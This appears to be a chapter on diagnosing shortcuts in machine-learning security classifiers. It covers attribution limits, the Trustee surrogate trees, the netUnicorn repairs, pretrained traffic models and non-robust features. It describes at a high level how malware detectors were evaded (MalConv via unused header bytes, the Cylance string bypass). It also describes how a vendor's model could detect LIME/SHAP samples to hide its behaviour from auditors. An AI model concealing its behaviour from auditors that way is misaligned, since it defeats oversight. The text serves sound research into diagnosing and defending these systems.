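Anyone who can run a model can find out what it does without an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues propose this as the alternative and calculate what it costs. To check whether a feature matters within a range of width δ, they pick n random values in the range and see whether any of them changes the output. Suppose the slope never exceeds L and the feature can change the output by at least ε. The method never gives a false alarm, and its chance of detecting the effect is

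1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, each query has a 40% chance of revealing the effect, so five queries give a more than 90% chance of finding it. But if the effect depends on a combination of features, a query reveals it only when all of those features have suitable values at once. For ten features, the chance per query falls to 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500, and reaching 90% takes about 22,000 queries. For 20 features, it takes more than 200 million. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that in the worst case no other way of choosing queries does much better.

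Querying is therefore practical for checking a few features that someone already suspects, but not for searching all 1,536 bytes that Magika reads. It also requires a value for L, which is hard to obtain for a deep network.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit. When features are strongly correlated, a full ranking of their importance can't be both faithful to each model and stable from one model to another. For example, two equally accurate malware detectors might rely on different members of a correlated pair, so a ranking that is accurate for one would be wrong for the other. Repairing a model by retraining it produces a new model, so the earlier ranking may no longer be accurate.

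*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) points out that SHAP explains an output relative to background data, not a particular change. It uses the changed input as the baseline instead, so the attributions add up to the actual effect of the change. In the two-unit network, moving from (0.6, 0.2) to (1.6, 0.8) raised the score by 1.6. Changing x1 alone lowered it by 1.4 and changing x2 alone raised it by 2.0, so the remaining 1.0 comes from their interaction. An ordinary Shapley calculation would split that 1.0 equally, giving −0.9 and +2.5, whereas *Aumann-SHAP* divides it according to the shape of the model between the two inputs. These attributions describe a real change, but someone has to specify the change first and run the model on it.

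Another approach uses logic instead of slopes and averages. It looks for sets of features whose values guarantee the output, so that changing the other features cannot alter it. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) applies logic-based attribution to network security and compares it with SHAP. The paper also examines how long the explanations take to compute, which matters when alerts arrive continuously.

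### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

People troubleshooting a model often want to know whether it relies on a shortcut, as the wolf classifier relied on snow. This is a less demanding question than how the output will change. LIME helped make the wolf example famous because its explanations highlighted the snow. But in many such demonstrations, the researchers already knew or suspected what the shortcut was.

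Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder case, imagining an engineer who receives a finished model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. To create such models, they used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one category. They then added the same artefact to images that the model had placed in other categories. They counted the model as relying on the artefact if more than 85% of these images moved to the category linked to it. For comparison models, fewer than 10% could move.

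For feature attributions, the main measure was how closely a picture of the attributions resembled an ideal one that highlighted only the artefact. Unrelated images score close to zero on this scale, and anything above 0.75 counts as high. When the artefact was a tag and the image contained it, the four attribution methods scored between 0.47 and 0.88, so an engineer who knew where to look would probably have noticed. For blurred backgrounds they scored between 0.13 and 0.35. (The paper's appendix also lists scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for blur in the hand X-rays, under another name for what appears to be the same measure, so the size of this failure is uncertain.)

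The attributions also gave false alarms, highlighting the tag in models that didn't rely on it, with scores from 0.41 to 0.81. For the dog photographs, the gradient matched the ideal picture slightly better in these models (0.76) than in the models that did use the tag (0.71). An engineer who saw the tag highlighted therefore couldn't have told whether the model relied on it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some were warned that the model might rely on a shortcut. Among those who weren't, the median rating for faulty models was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds tested, so explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. Among those who were warned, only the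 group using TCAV, which measures a model's dependence on a concept the user names, such as "stripes", had a median as low as 2. The median for users of SmoothGrad, the attribution method in the study, was still 3.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, partly disagree. They argue that explanations do contain evidence of unknown shortcuts but that people can't see it. For each artefact, they trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without, using simple pictures of shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model had produced it. On models it hadn't seen, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with Integrated Gradients on one dataset and about 99% of the time or better on the other. On the easier dataset, it was almost as accurate when the image didn't contain the artefact and belonged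 to an unrelated category, where a person would see nothing unusual.

The result is good evidence that a shortcut leaves traces in a model's attributions, but it doesn't help the engineer with the knee model much. Although a human observer didn't know about the shortcut, the classifier had been trained on 70 models with the same artefact and 70 without it. Someone able to build those training models would already know what to look for.

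### What Integrated Gradients revealed about MalConv

Attributions have nevertheless helped people diagnose real security classifiers. In *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019) applied Integrated Gradients to MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a Windows program. Earlier researchers had found that MalConv was easy to fool but had not clearly explained why.

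Demetrio and colleagues used an empty file as their baseline because it produced no response from MalConv. A file filled with zeros, the more obvious choice, got a 20% probability of being malware. They then added up the attributions for each part of a malicious program. The program's code had a large effect, but the headers, which describe the file to the operating system, had a larger one. MalConv also gave weight to bytes in a header left over from DOS, the system that preceded Windows. Modern Windows ignores nearly all of that header, whose contents are much the same in harmless and malicious programs, so it should not help to distinguish them.

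By the theorem, a feature can have a large attribution even when changing it would do nothing, so the attributions alone did not prove that these bytes mattered. Demetrio and colleagues tested this by taking 60 malicious programs and altering only bytes in the old header that Windows doesn't use. MalConv reclassified 52 of them as harmless.

The diagnosis succeeded because the researchers used the attributions to form a hypothesis and then tested it. A file can contain a million bytes, too many to test in every combination, but the attributions narrowed the search to a small region. The researchers also knew enough about Windows programs to see that high attributions there were suspicious. With the blurred backgrounds, the attributions didn't highlight any particular region, and nobody had reason to suspect blur. The theorem doesn't conflict with the successful diagnosis, because it applies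 to people who have only the attributions.

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) also found that features unrelated to security contributed strongly to the output of four systems: two Android malware detectors, a detector of malicious PDFs and a detector of vulnerable source code. The PDF detector gave weight to the number of US-letter-sized boxes in a document, and the vulnerability detector to semicolons and brackets. Warnecke and colleagues concluded that explanations should be a standard part of security systems, partly to find such flaws in the training data.

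### Choosing an explanation

An analyst who wants a hypothesis still has to choose a method. Warnecke and colleagues compared six methods and found that their lists of the ten most important features differed considerably. For one piece of code, LIME counted two variables as evidence against a vulnerability, while another method counted the same variables as evidence for it.

They compared the lists by removing the highest-ranked features and measuring how quickly the classifier's score for its original answer fell. Integrated Gradients did best on average and SHAP did worst. Both methods were close to guessing in the experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues, but those experiments changed the inputs differently. Removing a feature usually means setting it to zero, which moves the input towards the kind of baseline that Integrated Gradients commonly uses. Bilodeau and colleagues moved features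 slightly up or down from their current values. Integrated Gradients may therefore be a reasonable guide to the effect of removing a feature but a poor guide to the effect of changing it slightly.

LIME and SHAP also rely on random samples, so they can give different results for the same input. When Warnecke and colleagues ran them three times on the same inputs, fewer than half of the top ten features matched between runs on three of the systems. On an Android detector that reads apps with as many as 530,000 instructions, the overlap in the top 50 features was 4% for LIME and less than 1% for SHAP. Taking more samples would probably help but would also take longer. Methods based on slopes gave the same result every time.

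Random sampling can also fail to produce any explanation. Removing features often makes a malicious app look harmless but rarely makes a harmless app look malicious, so the output may not change. An analyst who wanted to know why the detector had let a harmless-looking app through might then get a score of zero for every feature. In the other Android detector, this problem affected more than 65% of the dataset.

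Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reached similar conclusions after testing nine methods on spotting anomalies in system logs, predicting malware and detecting adversarial images. The methods disagreed widely, and those that work backwards through the network identified relevant features better than those that perturb the input. Bhusal and colleagues also interviewed security experts, who found the explanations hard to use and often at odds with what they knew about the threats. Good scores on numerical tests did not guarantee a useful explanation, because a method could score well while giving high importance to irrelevant features.

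*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) calls SHAP and LIME well established in intrusion detection, but adds that they show associations within a model and do not by themselves establish causes.

In security, someone may also tamper with the explanation. Warnecke and colleagues review three kinds of attack. An attacker can alter an input so that the model misclassifies it while the explanation still looks normal, or so that the explanation changes completely while the classification stays the same. A dishonest vendor can also build a model that detects the artificial samples LIME and SHAP generate and gives harmless-looking outputs for them, hiding its real behaviour from an auditor. Most of this research used images, and the attacks are harder to carry out on programs, where a careless change stops the file from working. Warnecke and colleagues still rated all six explanation methods as weak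 against such attacks.

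## Can a simple surrogate model reveal why a security classifier fails?

A feature attribution explains one output at a time, so an analyst has to look for a pattern across many of them to learn how a detector works in general. A surrogate model, which is a readable imitation of the black box, shows this more directly. Engineers train it across a whole dataset on the black box's outputs instead of the true labels. Its fidelity is how often it gives the same output as the black box on a stated set of inputs. Fidelity is different from accuracy because a faithful surrogate also reproduces the black box's mistakes, such as classifying a video call as an attack.

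Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built a surrogate tool called Trustee to help network operators decide whether to rely on a classifier. They tried it on published classifiers, several with nearly perfect scores, and found that some had learned quirks of their datasets and very little about attacks.

### Why a good test score can hide a shortcut

Many rules may fit the same labelled examples equally well. For the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow, a rule about ears and muzzles might have fitted too, and testing on more photos from the same collection couldn't have shown which rule it had learned. This is an example of underspecification, in which the training data and the test score don't determine which rule the model has learned, although the rules give different answers on other data. A shortcut is one of the rules the model may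 learn.

Network data are especially prone to this. Real traffic is private and hard to label, so researchers often generate their own in a small test network, with attacks coming from one or two machines and harmless traffic from others. Any peculiarity of the attacking machine then predicts the label. A person who looks through the wolf photos may notice the snow, but hardly anyone would notice an odd number in a packet header. (A packet is a small unit of network traffic, and its header holds the addresses and other details needed to deliver it.)

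Jacobs and colleagues look for three signs of underspecification: a shortcut, a dataset with so many coincidental patterns that a model can lose one and use another, and failure on realistic inputs that differ from the training data. Finding any of these is enough to show that a model can't be trusted, but a model may be untrustworthy even if none are found.

### How Trustee builds a readable tree

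Trustee's surrogate is a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions about input features in which each path ends in a category. With the settings that Jacobs and colleagues suggest as a starting point, it works as follows:

1. Trustee runs the black box on the training data and records its outputs.
2. It draws a random 30% of the data and fits a decision tree to part of that sample.
3. It tests the tree on the rest of the sample. Wherever the tree and the black box disagree, it adds the input and the black box's output to the data again, so that later trees are more likely to learn from it.
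4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has 50 trees, and keeps the one with the highest fidelity.
5. It prunes this tree to the ten branches that classify the most inputs.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has ten pruned trees, and outputs the one that agrees most often with the others.

Trustee includes the last step because different samples produce different trees. When Jacobs and colleagues ran Trustee 50 times on one detector without this step, most of the trees agreed closely with one another, but a few had an average agreement of only about 80%. An analyst who got one of those few could have been misled.

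Pruning makes the tree readable, since the full tree for the same detector had 899 nodes, counting questions and end points. Jacobs and colleagues argue that the branches they cut mostly reflect quirks of the training data and don't matter when explaining the model's main decisions. Their argument is reasonable for finding a shortcut that affects most of the data, but less reassuring for predicting attacks, because an attacker looks for the rare inputs that a pruned tree leaves out.

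Trustee measures fidelity with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The rest of this section also uses F1 for accuracy. For an attack detector, precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that set off an alarm.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 only if both are 1. When Trustee measures fidelity, the black box's outputs take the place of the true labels.

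The tool then produces a trust report for an expert. The report shows how many inputs follow each branch of the tree and how the values of each important feature are distributed. It also shows how well the black box performs when retrained without the most important features. If the tree needs only a handful of features, the model may have found a shortcut, or the task may be so easy that it doesn't need machine learning. If accuracy barely falls without the top features, the dataset probably contains many coincidental patterns. Deciding between such possibilities takes knowledge of networks, and Jacobs and colleagues say the report alone is generally not enough for a diagnosis. The expert still has to test the suspected cause by altering the data or collecting more.

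### A perfect imitation with a wrong prediction

One of the published classifiers was a neural network that detected traffic encrypted by a virtual private network (VPN). Its input was the first 784 bytes of each session, and its reported precision and recall were at least 99.9%. Jacobs and colleagues rebuilt the network and ran Trustee on it. The resulting tree branched only three times, on bytes 49, 43 and 47, and gave the same answer as the network on every test case.

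None of these bytes has anything to do with whether a session uses a VPN. All the non-VPN recordings in the dataset began with an Ethernet header, which carries the machines' hardware addresses, but about 90% of the VPN recordings had no such header. As a result, the same byte position usually held different information in the two groups. In most VPN sessions, byte 49 gave the transport protocol, which was always 6 or 17. In the other sessions, it was part of the sending machine's hardware address, and happened to be above 17 for all but two machines. The tree first split the sessions by whether byte 49 was 17 or less, then used the other two bytes to sort out the exceptions.

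Jacobs and colleagues then altered the three bytes in VPN sessions to look like those in non-VPN sessions. If the network worked like the tree, it would misclassify every VPN session. They also altered longer stretches of bytes.

| Bytes altered | Average F1 of the network |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

Altering the three bytes made no difference. The tree had matched the network perfectly on the original data but predicted the effect of this change incorrectly.

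For example, suppose a detector reads five yes/no features, which in the data are all 1 in VPN sessions and all 0 in other sessions. The detector answers "VPN" if at least three are 1. A surrogate that reads only the first feature matches the detector on every example. But if someone changes the first feature of a VPN session to 0, the surrogate's answer changes and the detector's doesn't, because four features are still 1. The surrogate and the detector agree on 22 of the 32 possible combinations of the five features. The data contain only two combinations, both among the 22, so the measured fidelity is 100%.

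In the VPN data, a missing header shifts every byte after it, so the same difference shows up at many byte positions. The tree needed only one byte to separate most of the sessions, while the network could use many. Closely matching the network's predictions on a dataset therefore doesn't show that the tree can predict how the network will respond when an input changes, which is what an engineer needs to know.

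The tree still helped with troubleshooting. It led the researchers to the headers, where they found the misalignment that explained why so many other bytes would work equally well. Altering the first 128 bytes, about a sixth of the input, then brought the network's accuracy close to that of random guessing.

The fall to 0.398 shows that the VPN network depended on the 128 altered bytes, but not that the other 656 contain nothing a retrained network could use. Altering bytes at random produces unfamiliar inputs, which can lower a classifier's score by themselves. *Shortcut in Generalization* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect for two traffic classifiers, YaTC and NetMamba, on another dataset. Both lost 11 to 13 points of F1 (on a scale of 0 to 100) when the network addresses were set to zero only in the test data, but recovered almost all of the loss when the addresses were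 also set to zero in the training data. The models could do the task without the addresses, so the original drop came mostly from the unfamiliar format.

Researchers often use this dataset to test classifiers of encrypted traffic, but *Decoding the Enigma of Encrypted Network Traffic Classifiers* (Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues, 2025) found no standard encryption protocols in 98.9% of the dataset's sessions.

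### Heartbleed attacks with one habit changed

Heartbleed was a flaw in widely used encryption software. A computer can send a server a short "heartbeat" message and ask for it back. In a Heartbleed attack, the attacker overstates the message's length, and a vulnerable server fills the rest of its reply with whatever is stored nearby in its memory.

Jacobs and colleagues examined a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. It was trained to recognise Heartbleed and 12 other attacks in a popular dataset, CIC-IDS-2017, using 78 features of each flow (the packets exchanged in one connection). Several studies had reported precision and recall above 99% on this data. But the test set, a quarter of the data, contained as few as three examples of Heartbleed and as many as 680,000 of another attack, so a perfect score on Heartbleed could mean only three correct answers.

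After the researchers balanced the training data, Trustee's pruned tree identified every Heartbleed attack by checking whether the server's longest packet exceeded about 12,000 bytes. This check makes sense because the attack works by getting the server to send overlong replies. When the researchers removed that feature, the total time between the server's packets separated the attacks almost as well. The recorded traffic showed that the attacker in the dataset had never closed the connection between heartbeat messages, which made both features unusually high.

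They then generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool, but closed the connection once the server had leaked data. The random forest missed all of them, and its F1 score for Heartbleed fell from 1.0 to 0.

The tree would not have predicted this failure either. The server's longest packets were about as long in the new attacks as in the old ones, so the tree's packet-length test should still have caught them. The tree therefore wrongly predicted success here, after wrongly predicting failure for the VPN detector. The researchers found the weakness by looking for the next-best feature and reading the traffic itself.

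### A detector that recognised machines

The third classifier, nPrintML, treats every bit of a packet's headers as a separate feature so that engineers don't have to choose features by hand. The first five packets of a flow produce 4,480 features. nPrintML reached an F1 of 0.999 on attacks from CIC-IDS-2017.

Trustee's tree, which had a fidelity of 0.999, relied first on bits of the time-to-live field. The sending computer sets this number, often to 64 or 128 depending on its operating system, and each router on the way reduces it by one. In the dataset, all the attacks came from outside the network and all the harmless traffic came from inside. Most attacks came from a machine running Kali Linux, which starts at 64, and one type came from a Windows machine, which starts at 128. The detector could therefore use the field to identify which machine had sent a packet, without recognising the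 attack itself.

Removing the field didn't solve the problem. Jacobs and colleagues deleted it and other prominent features in turn, retraining each time, until only the optional part of one header was left. The model still reached 0.990. With thousands of features and few machines, the data always contained another coincidence the model could use.

They also tested the original model on 12 hours of traffic from a university campus, using alerts from an established intrusion detection system as labels. The model's average F1 was 0.282. It recognised none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows and few of the port scans, in which an attacker checks which services on a machine respond. The tree helps explain why it missed so many port scans. In the training data, most scans consisted of a single packet, so the model had learned to look for a missing second packet. Most scanners on the campus network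 sent a second packet to avoid triggering a defence on the target.

Jacobs and colleagues also used Trustee to find evidence of problems in four other systems, though they call some of these problems only "likely" or "potential". They warn that their handful of cases doesn't represent the field, since they could examine only systems with public code and data.

### Troubleshooting a detector from start to finish

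The researchers in these cases only diagnosed faults, but Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues (2023) also repaired one in *In Search of netUnicorn*. They built netUnicorn, a platform that makes it easy to generate and record traffic on many machines, so an engineer who discovers a shortcut can change how the data are collected and try again.

The researchers built detectors for attackers who guess passwords for a web service by brute force. They trained four models, two neural networks and two built from decision trees, on 84 features of each connection. They collected the training data on a campus network and tested the models on traffic between machines at three cloud companies.

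| Training data | Main feature in the explanation | F1 on the training network | F1 on the cloud network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | Time to live | 1.0 for all four | 0.56 to 0.66 |
| Second version | Server's initial window size | 0.97 to 1.0 | 0.61 to 0.78 |
| Third version | Packet and segment sizes | 0.88 to 0.97 | 0.92 to 0.95 |

In the first round, Trustee's trees for all four models first split on whether the time to live was 63 or less. Beltiukov and colleagues checked the campus network and found that nearly all the machines producing harmless traffic had the same time-to-live value. The models classified traffic with almost any other value as an attack, which explained why most of their errors in the cloud were false alarms.

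The researchers collected new data with a more varied mix of machines. The scores improved only a little, and the trees now split first on the server's initial window size, which is the amount of data the server is initially ready to receive. A server under attack may be busy, so window size could be weakly related to an attack, but it shouldn't be the main basis for detecting one. For the third version of the data, the researchers made the attack tool open a separate connection for each guess, added more harmless traffic, and made that traffic more varied. The trees then relied on packet and segment sizes, which plausibly distinguish repetitive login attempts from normal use.

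For most models, scores on the training network fell as scores on the cloud network rose. An engineer with only the training network's scores would have chosen the first version, which was the worst.

Explanations clearly contributed to the repair, but the surrogate may not have been essential, because other kinds of explanation can also find a single dominant feature. Beltiukov and colleagues also ran LIME and SHAP on 100 inputs, and in the first round both ranked time to live first every time. In the second round, both again identified the same feature as Trustee. Beltiukov and colleagues correctly say that such results can't by themselves establish that a model uses a shortcut in general, but they also needed their knowledge of the network to interpret the trees.

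Other repairs came closer to the paper's method than its summary suggests. Doubling the data without changing how it was collected did little for the first version, with scores of 0.51 to 0.57. Adding random noise to the suspect feature gave 0.66 to 0.68 in the first round and 0.72 to 0.83 in the second. Deleting the suspect feature from the second version brought the two neural networks to 0.91 and 0.89 without any new traffic, not far below the final scores, but the other two models reached only 0.58 and 0.63. Creating synthetic examples gave scores of 0.41 to 0.75 on the first two versions and 0.93 to 0.96 on the third, about the same as the third version alone.

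These results are good evidence that better data made the difference. They are weaker evidence for the value of explanations, because deleting a feature or adding noise to it also requires knowing which feature to suspect. The study didn't compare the full method with engineers who tried to vary the traffic without seeing any explanation, which would have been a stricter test.

Beltiukov and colleagues found no obvious shortcuts in the final models, but they do not claim that none remain. The models still depended on the details of the attack. When the researchers generated password-guessing attacks with a different tool, the models' average F1 was about 0.85. Retraining on attacks from both tools raised it to 0.93.

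In the first round, four models of different kinds learned the same shortcut, so the cause was in the data. A decision tree trained directly on that data would very probably have learned the shortcut too, but an engineer could have seen it in the tree immediately, without building a surrogate.

### Checks on newer traffic classifiers

Many newer traffic classifiers are pretrained. They learn general patterns from a large amount of unlabelled traffic before training on labelled examples for a particular task. Developers hoped this would make the models less dependent on the quirks of one small dataset.

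Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, tested this with ET-BERT and several similar models. One task was to identify which of 120 websites an encrypted packet came from. ET-BERT was 97.4% accurate when the researchers divided packets at random between training and testing, as most earlier studies had done for this kind of task. When they kept all packets from a connection on the same side, its accuracy was 28.0%. (They also balanced the training data in the second case, which may account for some of the fall.)

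The shortcut uses the sequence numbers that connections give their data. TCP, the most common transport protocol, starts each connection's numbers at a random value and counts up from there, so packets from one connection have similar numbers. If some of those packets are in the training data, the model can match others to the same connection and so identify the website. Accuracy fell to 19.5% when Zhao and colleagues randomised these numbers and the timestamps in the test data only, but was 52.2% when they removed them from the training data as well. This gap again shows how much a test on altered inputs can exaggerate a model's dependence on a feature.

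Pretraining contributed almost nothing to the high score, since ET-BERT reached 97.1% even when it started from random parameters. With whole connections kept together, three simpler models that used header fields chosen by experts had F1 scores of 78 to 82 out of 100, better than any of the pretrained models on this task. But those scores depended heavily on the network addresses and dropped to about 40 without them. Pretrained models can also do well under fair conditions. One called netFound identified the website with 90.8% accuracy in a separate test on whole connections instead of single packets.

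Sometimes the input includes information that nearly reveals the label. Wickramasinghe and colleagues point out that researchers often label encrypted traffic by the server name that appears in plain text at the start of a connection, then leave that name in the model's input. They also list fields whose values are specific to one connection or depend on conditions at the time of recording, and report that none of the studies they surveyed masked these fields. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) adds that the recording process can create shortcuts that are not confined to a single field, for example if researchers record each application's traffic during a different period.

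Keeping connections together doesn't remove every shortcut, because a model may recognise the computer that opened them. Yu and colleagues tested models only on connections opened by computers absent from the training data. On the VPN dataset from the Trustee study, now with more than two traffic types to classify, YaTC's F1 fell from 78.3 to 23.2 and NetMamba's from 72.6 to 23.6. On a dataset of malware and ordinary applications, both models' F1 fell from about 99 to 75.

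Developers have begun to apply these lessons. *ProtoTab* (2026) describes a classifier designed to work without addresses or readable content, and splits its data by connection. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) uses statistical tests to look for features that predict the label only because of how the dataset was made. In *Demystifying Network Foundation Models*, Beltiukov, Guthula and colleagues (2025) altered header fields and measured how the internal representations of four pretrained models changed. They found that the models were inconsistently sensitive to the fields and depended on packet contents that encryption often hides in practice.

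Different tests for a shortcut can still give conflicting results. Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the VPN dataset using only the destination port, a number that identifies the service a packet is addressed to. Its F1 fell by 48 points when they kept each connection's packets together instead of splitting packets at random between training and test data, so much of the port's apparent value came from recognising connections. But when they removed the port from a classifier that used all the fields and retrained it, F1 fell by only 0.1 points, because the other fields made up for the loss. An engineer relying on the removal test would have concluded that the port didn't matter.

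## Why does repairing one weakness so often leave others?

When Jacobs and colleagues deleted the header fields that nPrintML relied on most, the retrained detector used other coincidences in the data and scored almost as well. Such leftover patterns can help attackers. In July 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, announced that CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that uses a neural network to detect malicious programs, relied too heavily on text associated with a particular video game. Malicious programs containing that text often passed as harmless.

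According to SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*, the researchers tested 384 malicious files and the product misjudged more than 83% of them. The CERT Coordination Center's vulnerability note, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), gives the researchers' figure as about 85% and Cylance's own, from internal tests, as 50%. The center's analysts thought the attack took little effort at either rate. Cylance objected to the researchers calling the method a "universal bypass", saying it got past only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances.

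The flaw may have started as a repair. SC Media reported that Cylance's programmers had whitelisted some of the game's files, perhaps to stop the product from flagging them by mistake.

Cylance corrected its cloud service within three days. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) described three changes. The company added controls to the parser, which extracts features from a file, to detect tampering and keep it from affecting the score. It strengthened the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight. It also removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. In a statement printed in CERT's note, the company said it had "fully remediated" the vulnerability.

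CERT's analysts expected the patch to block the text that Skylight had used and to make similar methods harder to find. But they wrote that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". They based this on an analogy with neural networks for face recognition and self-driving cars, which researchers had already fooled. They said they knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes deception harder. The MalConv study from the same year provides some evidence that it doesn't help much, since changing unused header bytes disguised most of the malicious programs.

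At Cylance's request, the testing company SE Labs then altered samples of common malware, using Skylight's techniques and others that attackers might try. BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that the updated product caught every variation. This is good evidence that the repair worked against the original attack and some similar ones, although the announcement doesn't give the number of samples or describe the additional techniques. The test doesn't refute CERT's concern, which was about features that nobody had yet thought to manipulate.

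### No line of code to change

In ordinary software, a programmer can usually trace a vulnerability to particular lines of code, change them and rerun the tests. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) asked what would happen if CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, included flaws in machine learning. They concluded that these entries would stay open for an unknown length of time, because nobody knows which lines of code to change or which other algorithm to use.

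Spring and colleagues compare this with the rounding errors computers make in decimal arithmetic, which can also cause vulnerabilities. Programmers know safe ways to handle rounding errors, but the team knew of no secure way to train a model by gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its errors. The catalogue does contain one Face ID flaw that Apple fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models", but Apple hasn't released the details.

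Developers usually correct a network by retraining it, which changes parameters that many inputs share. Correcting the output for one input can therefore change the outputs for others. The two-unit network scores an input as 2 × h1 − 3 × h2 and sounds an alarm at 0.5. Suppose the input x1 = 1.6, x2 = 0.8 is an attack. It scores 0.4, so the network misses it. Changing the weight on h2 from −3 to −2.8 raises the score to 0.56, and the alarm sounds.

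The new weight also raises the score of every other input where x1 is larger than x2, because h2 is on for all of them. When x1 is 1.6, the repair adds alarms for values of x2 between about 0.79 and 0.82. When x1 is 10, it adds them for values between about 2.19 and 2.5, a range that is almost ten times as wide and far from the attack that prompted the repair.

Changing a weight in the spam filter affected more messages than the one that got through, but the owner could list every combination that changed. Retraining a large network changes millions of parameters at once, and the owner learns how else its behavior changed mainly by testing. For example, training the guard models to ignore rewording helped on average, but made two of them less stable on responses they had confidently classified as safe.

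According to a CSET report on disclosing vulnerabilities, patches for machine learning often close a security hole only partly, and they can be expensive or reduce performance. For language models, Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency, warns against expecting a single patch to last and recommends continuous testing and updates to make new exploits too expensive for attackers to find.

### Patterns that predict well but change easily

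*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers one explanation for why weaknesses keep turning up. Training usually rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it uses any pattern that helps predict the label. Some of these patterns are invisible to people, and a small change to the input can reverse them. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features.

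A "feature" in their sense is any number f(x) that can be computed from an input x, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. If the two categories have the labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful when the average of y × f(x) is positive, meaning that the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to every input:

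average of [minimum over allowed δ of y × f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary inputs but fails this test.

For example, suppose a photo classifier can use two features, shape and texture, whose errors are independent. Shape is either +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. Texture is either +0.05 or −0.05 and matches it 95% of the time. The most accurate classifier follows texture whenever the two disagree, so it is right 95% of the time. But an attacker who can shift each feature by up to 0.1 can reverse the texture in any photo, which reduces this classifier's accuracy to zero. A classifier that follows shape is right 90% of the time, with or without the attacker.

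A non-robust feature, unlike the snow in the wolf photos, can still help predict the correct label in new photos, so testing on new data may not reveal that the model relies on it.

Ilyas and colleagues tested their explanation on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They first tried to remove the non-robust features from the training photos, using a network they had already made robust. For each training photo, they took an unrelated photo and gradually altered it until the robust network's last internal layer produced nearly the same values for both. They gave the altered photo the training photo's label. It contained the training photo's features that the robust network used, while its other features came from the unrelated photo and had no connection with the label.

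A new network trained in the ordinary way on these filtered photos was accurate on the original test photos and much more robust than usual. When the researchers filtered the photos with an ordinary network instead of a robust one, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

They then tried the opposite, making non-robust features the only useful ones. They altered each photo slightly so that an ordinary network mistook it for another category, then relabelled it with that wrong category. To a person, the whole collection looks mislabelled; a photo that obviously shows a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on this collection and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photos.

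| Training photos | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photos | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random wrong label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with a wrong label set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The ImageNet column uses a simplified version of ImageNet, a large photo collection. Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Under the fixed rule, all photos from one category received the same wrong label, so their visible content was consistently paired with the wrong answer. The network still learned to classify many ordinary photos correctly, so the tiny alterations must have contained information that predicts the category.

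This would also help explain why the attackers in the Gmail study could use substitute models. Networks trained on similar data are likely to learn many of the same non-robust features, so a change that fools one often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled photos. The designs that learned the most from these photos were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network.

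Goh (2019) narrowed these claims in *Robust Feature Leakage*, finding that faint traces of robust features had got into the randomly labeled photos. These traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. The fixed rule avoids this problem because any robust features that remain point to the wrong category.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that seem to contain no useful features. They fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas standard adversarial examples fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the mislabelling experiment, a network trained on standard adversarial examples classified 23.7% of ordinary photos correctly, compared with 2.5% for one trained on Nakkiran's examples.

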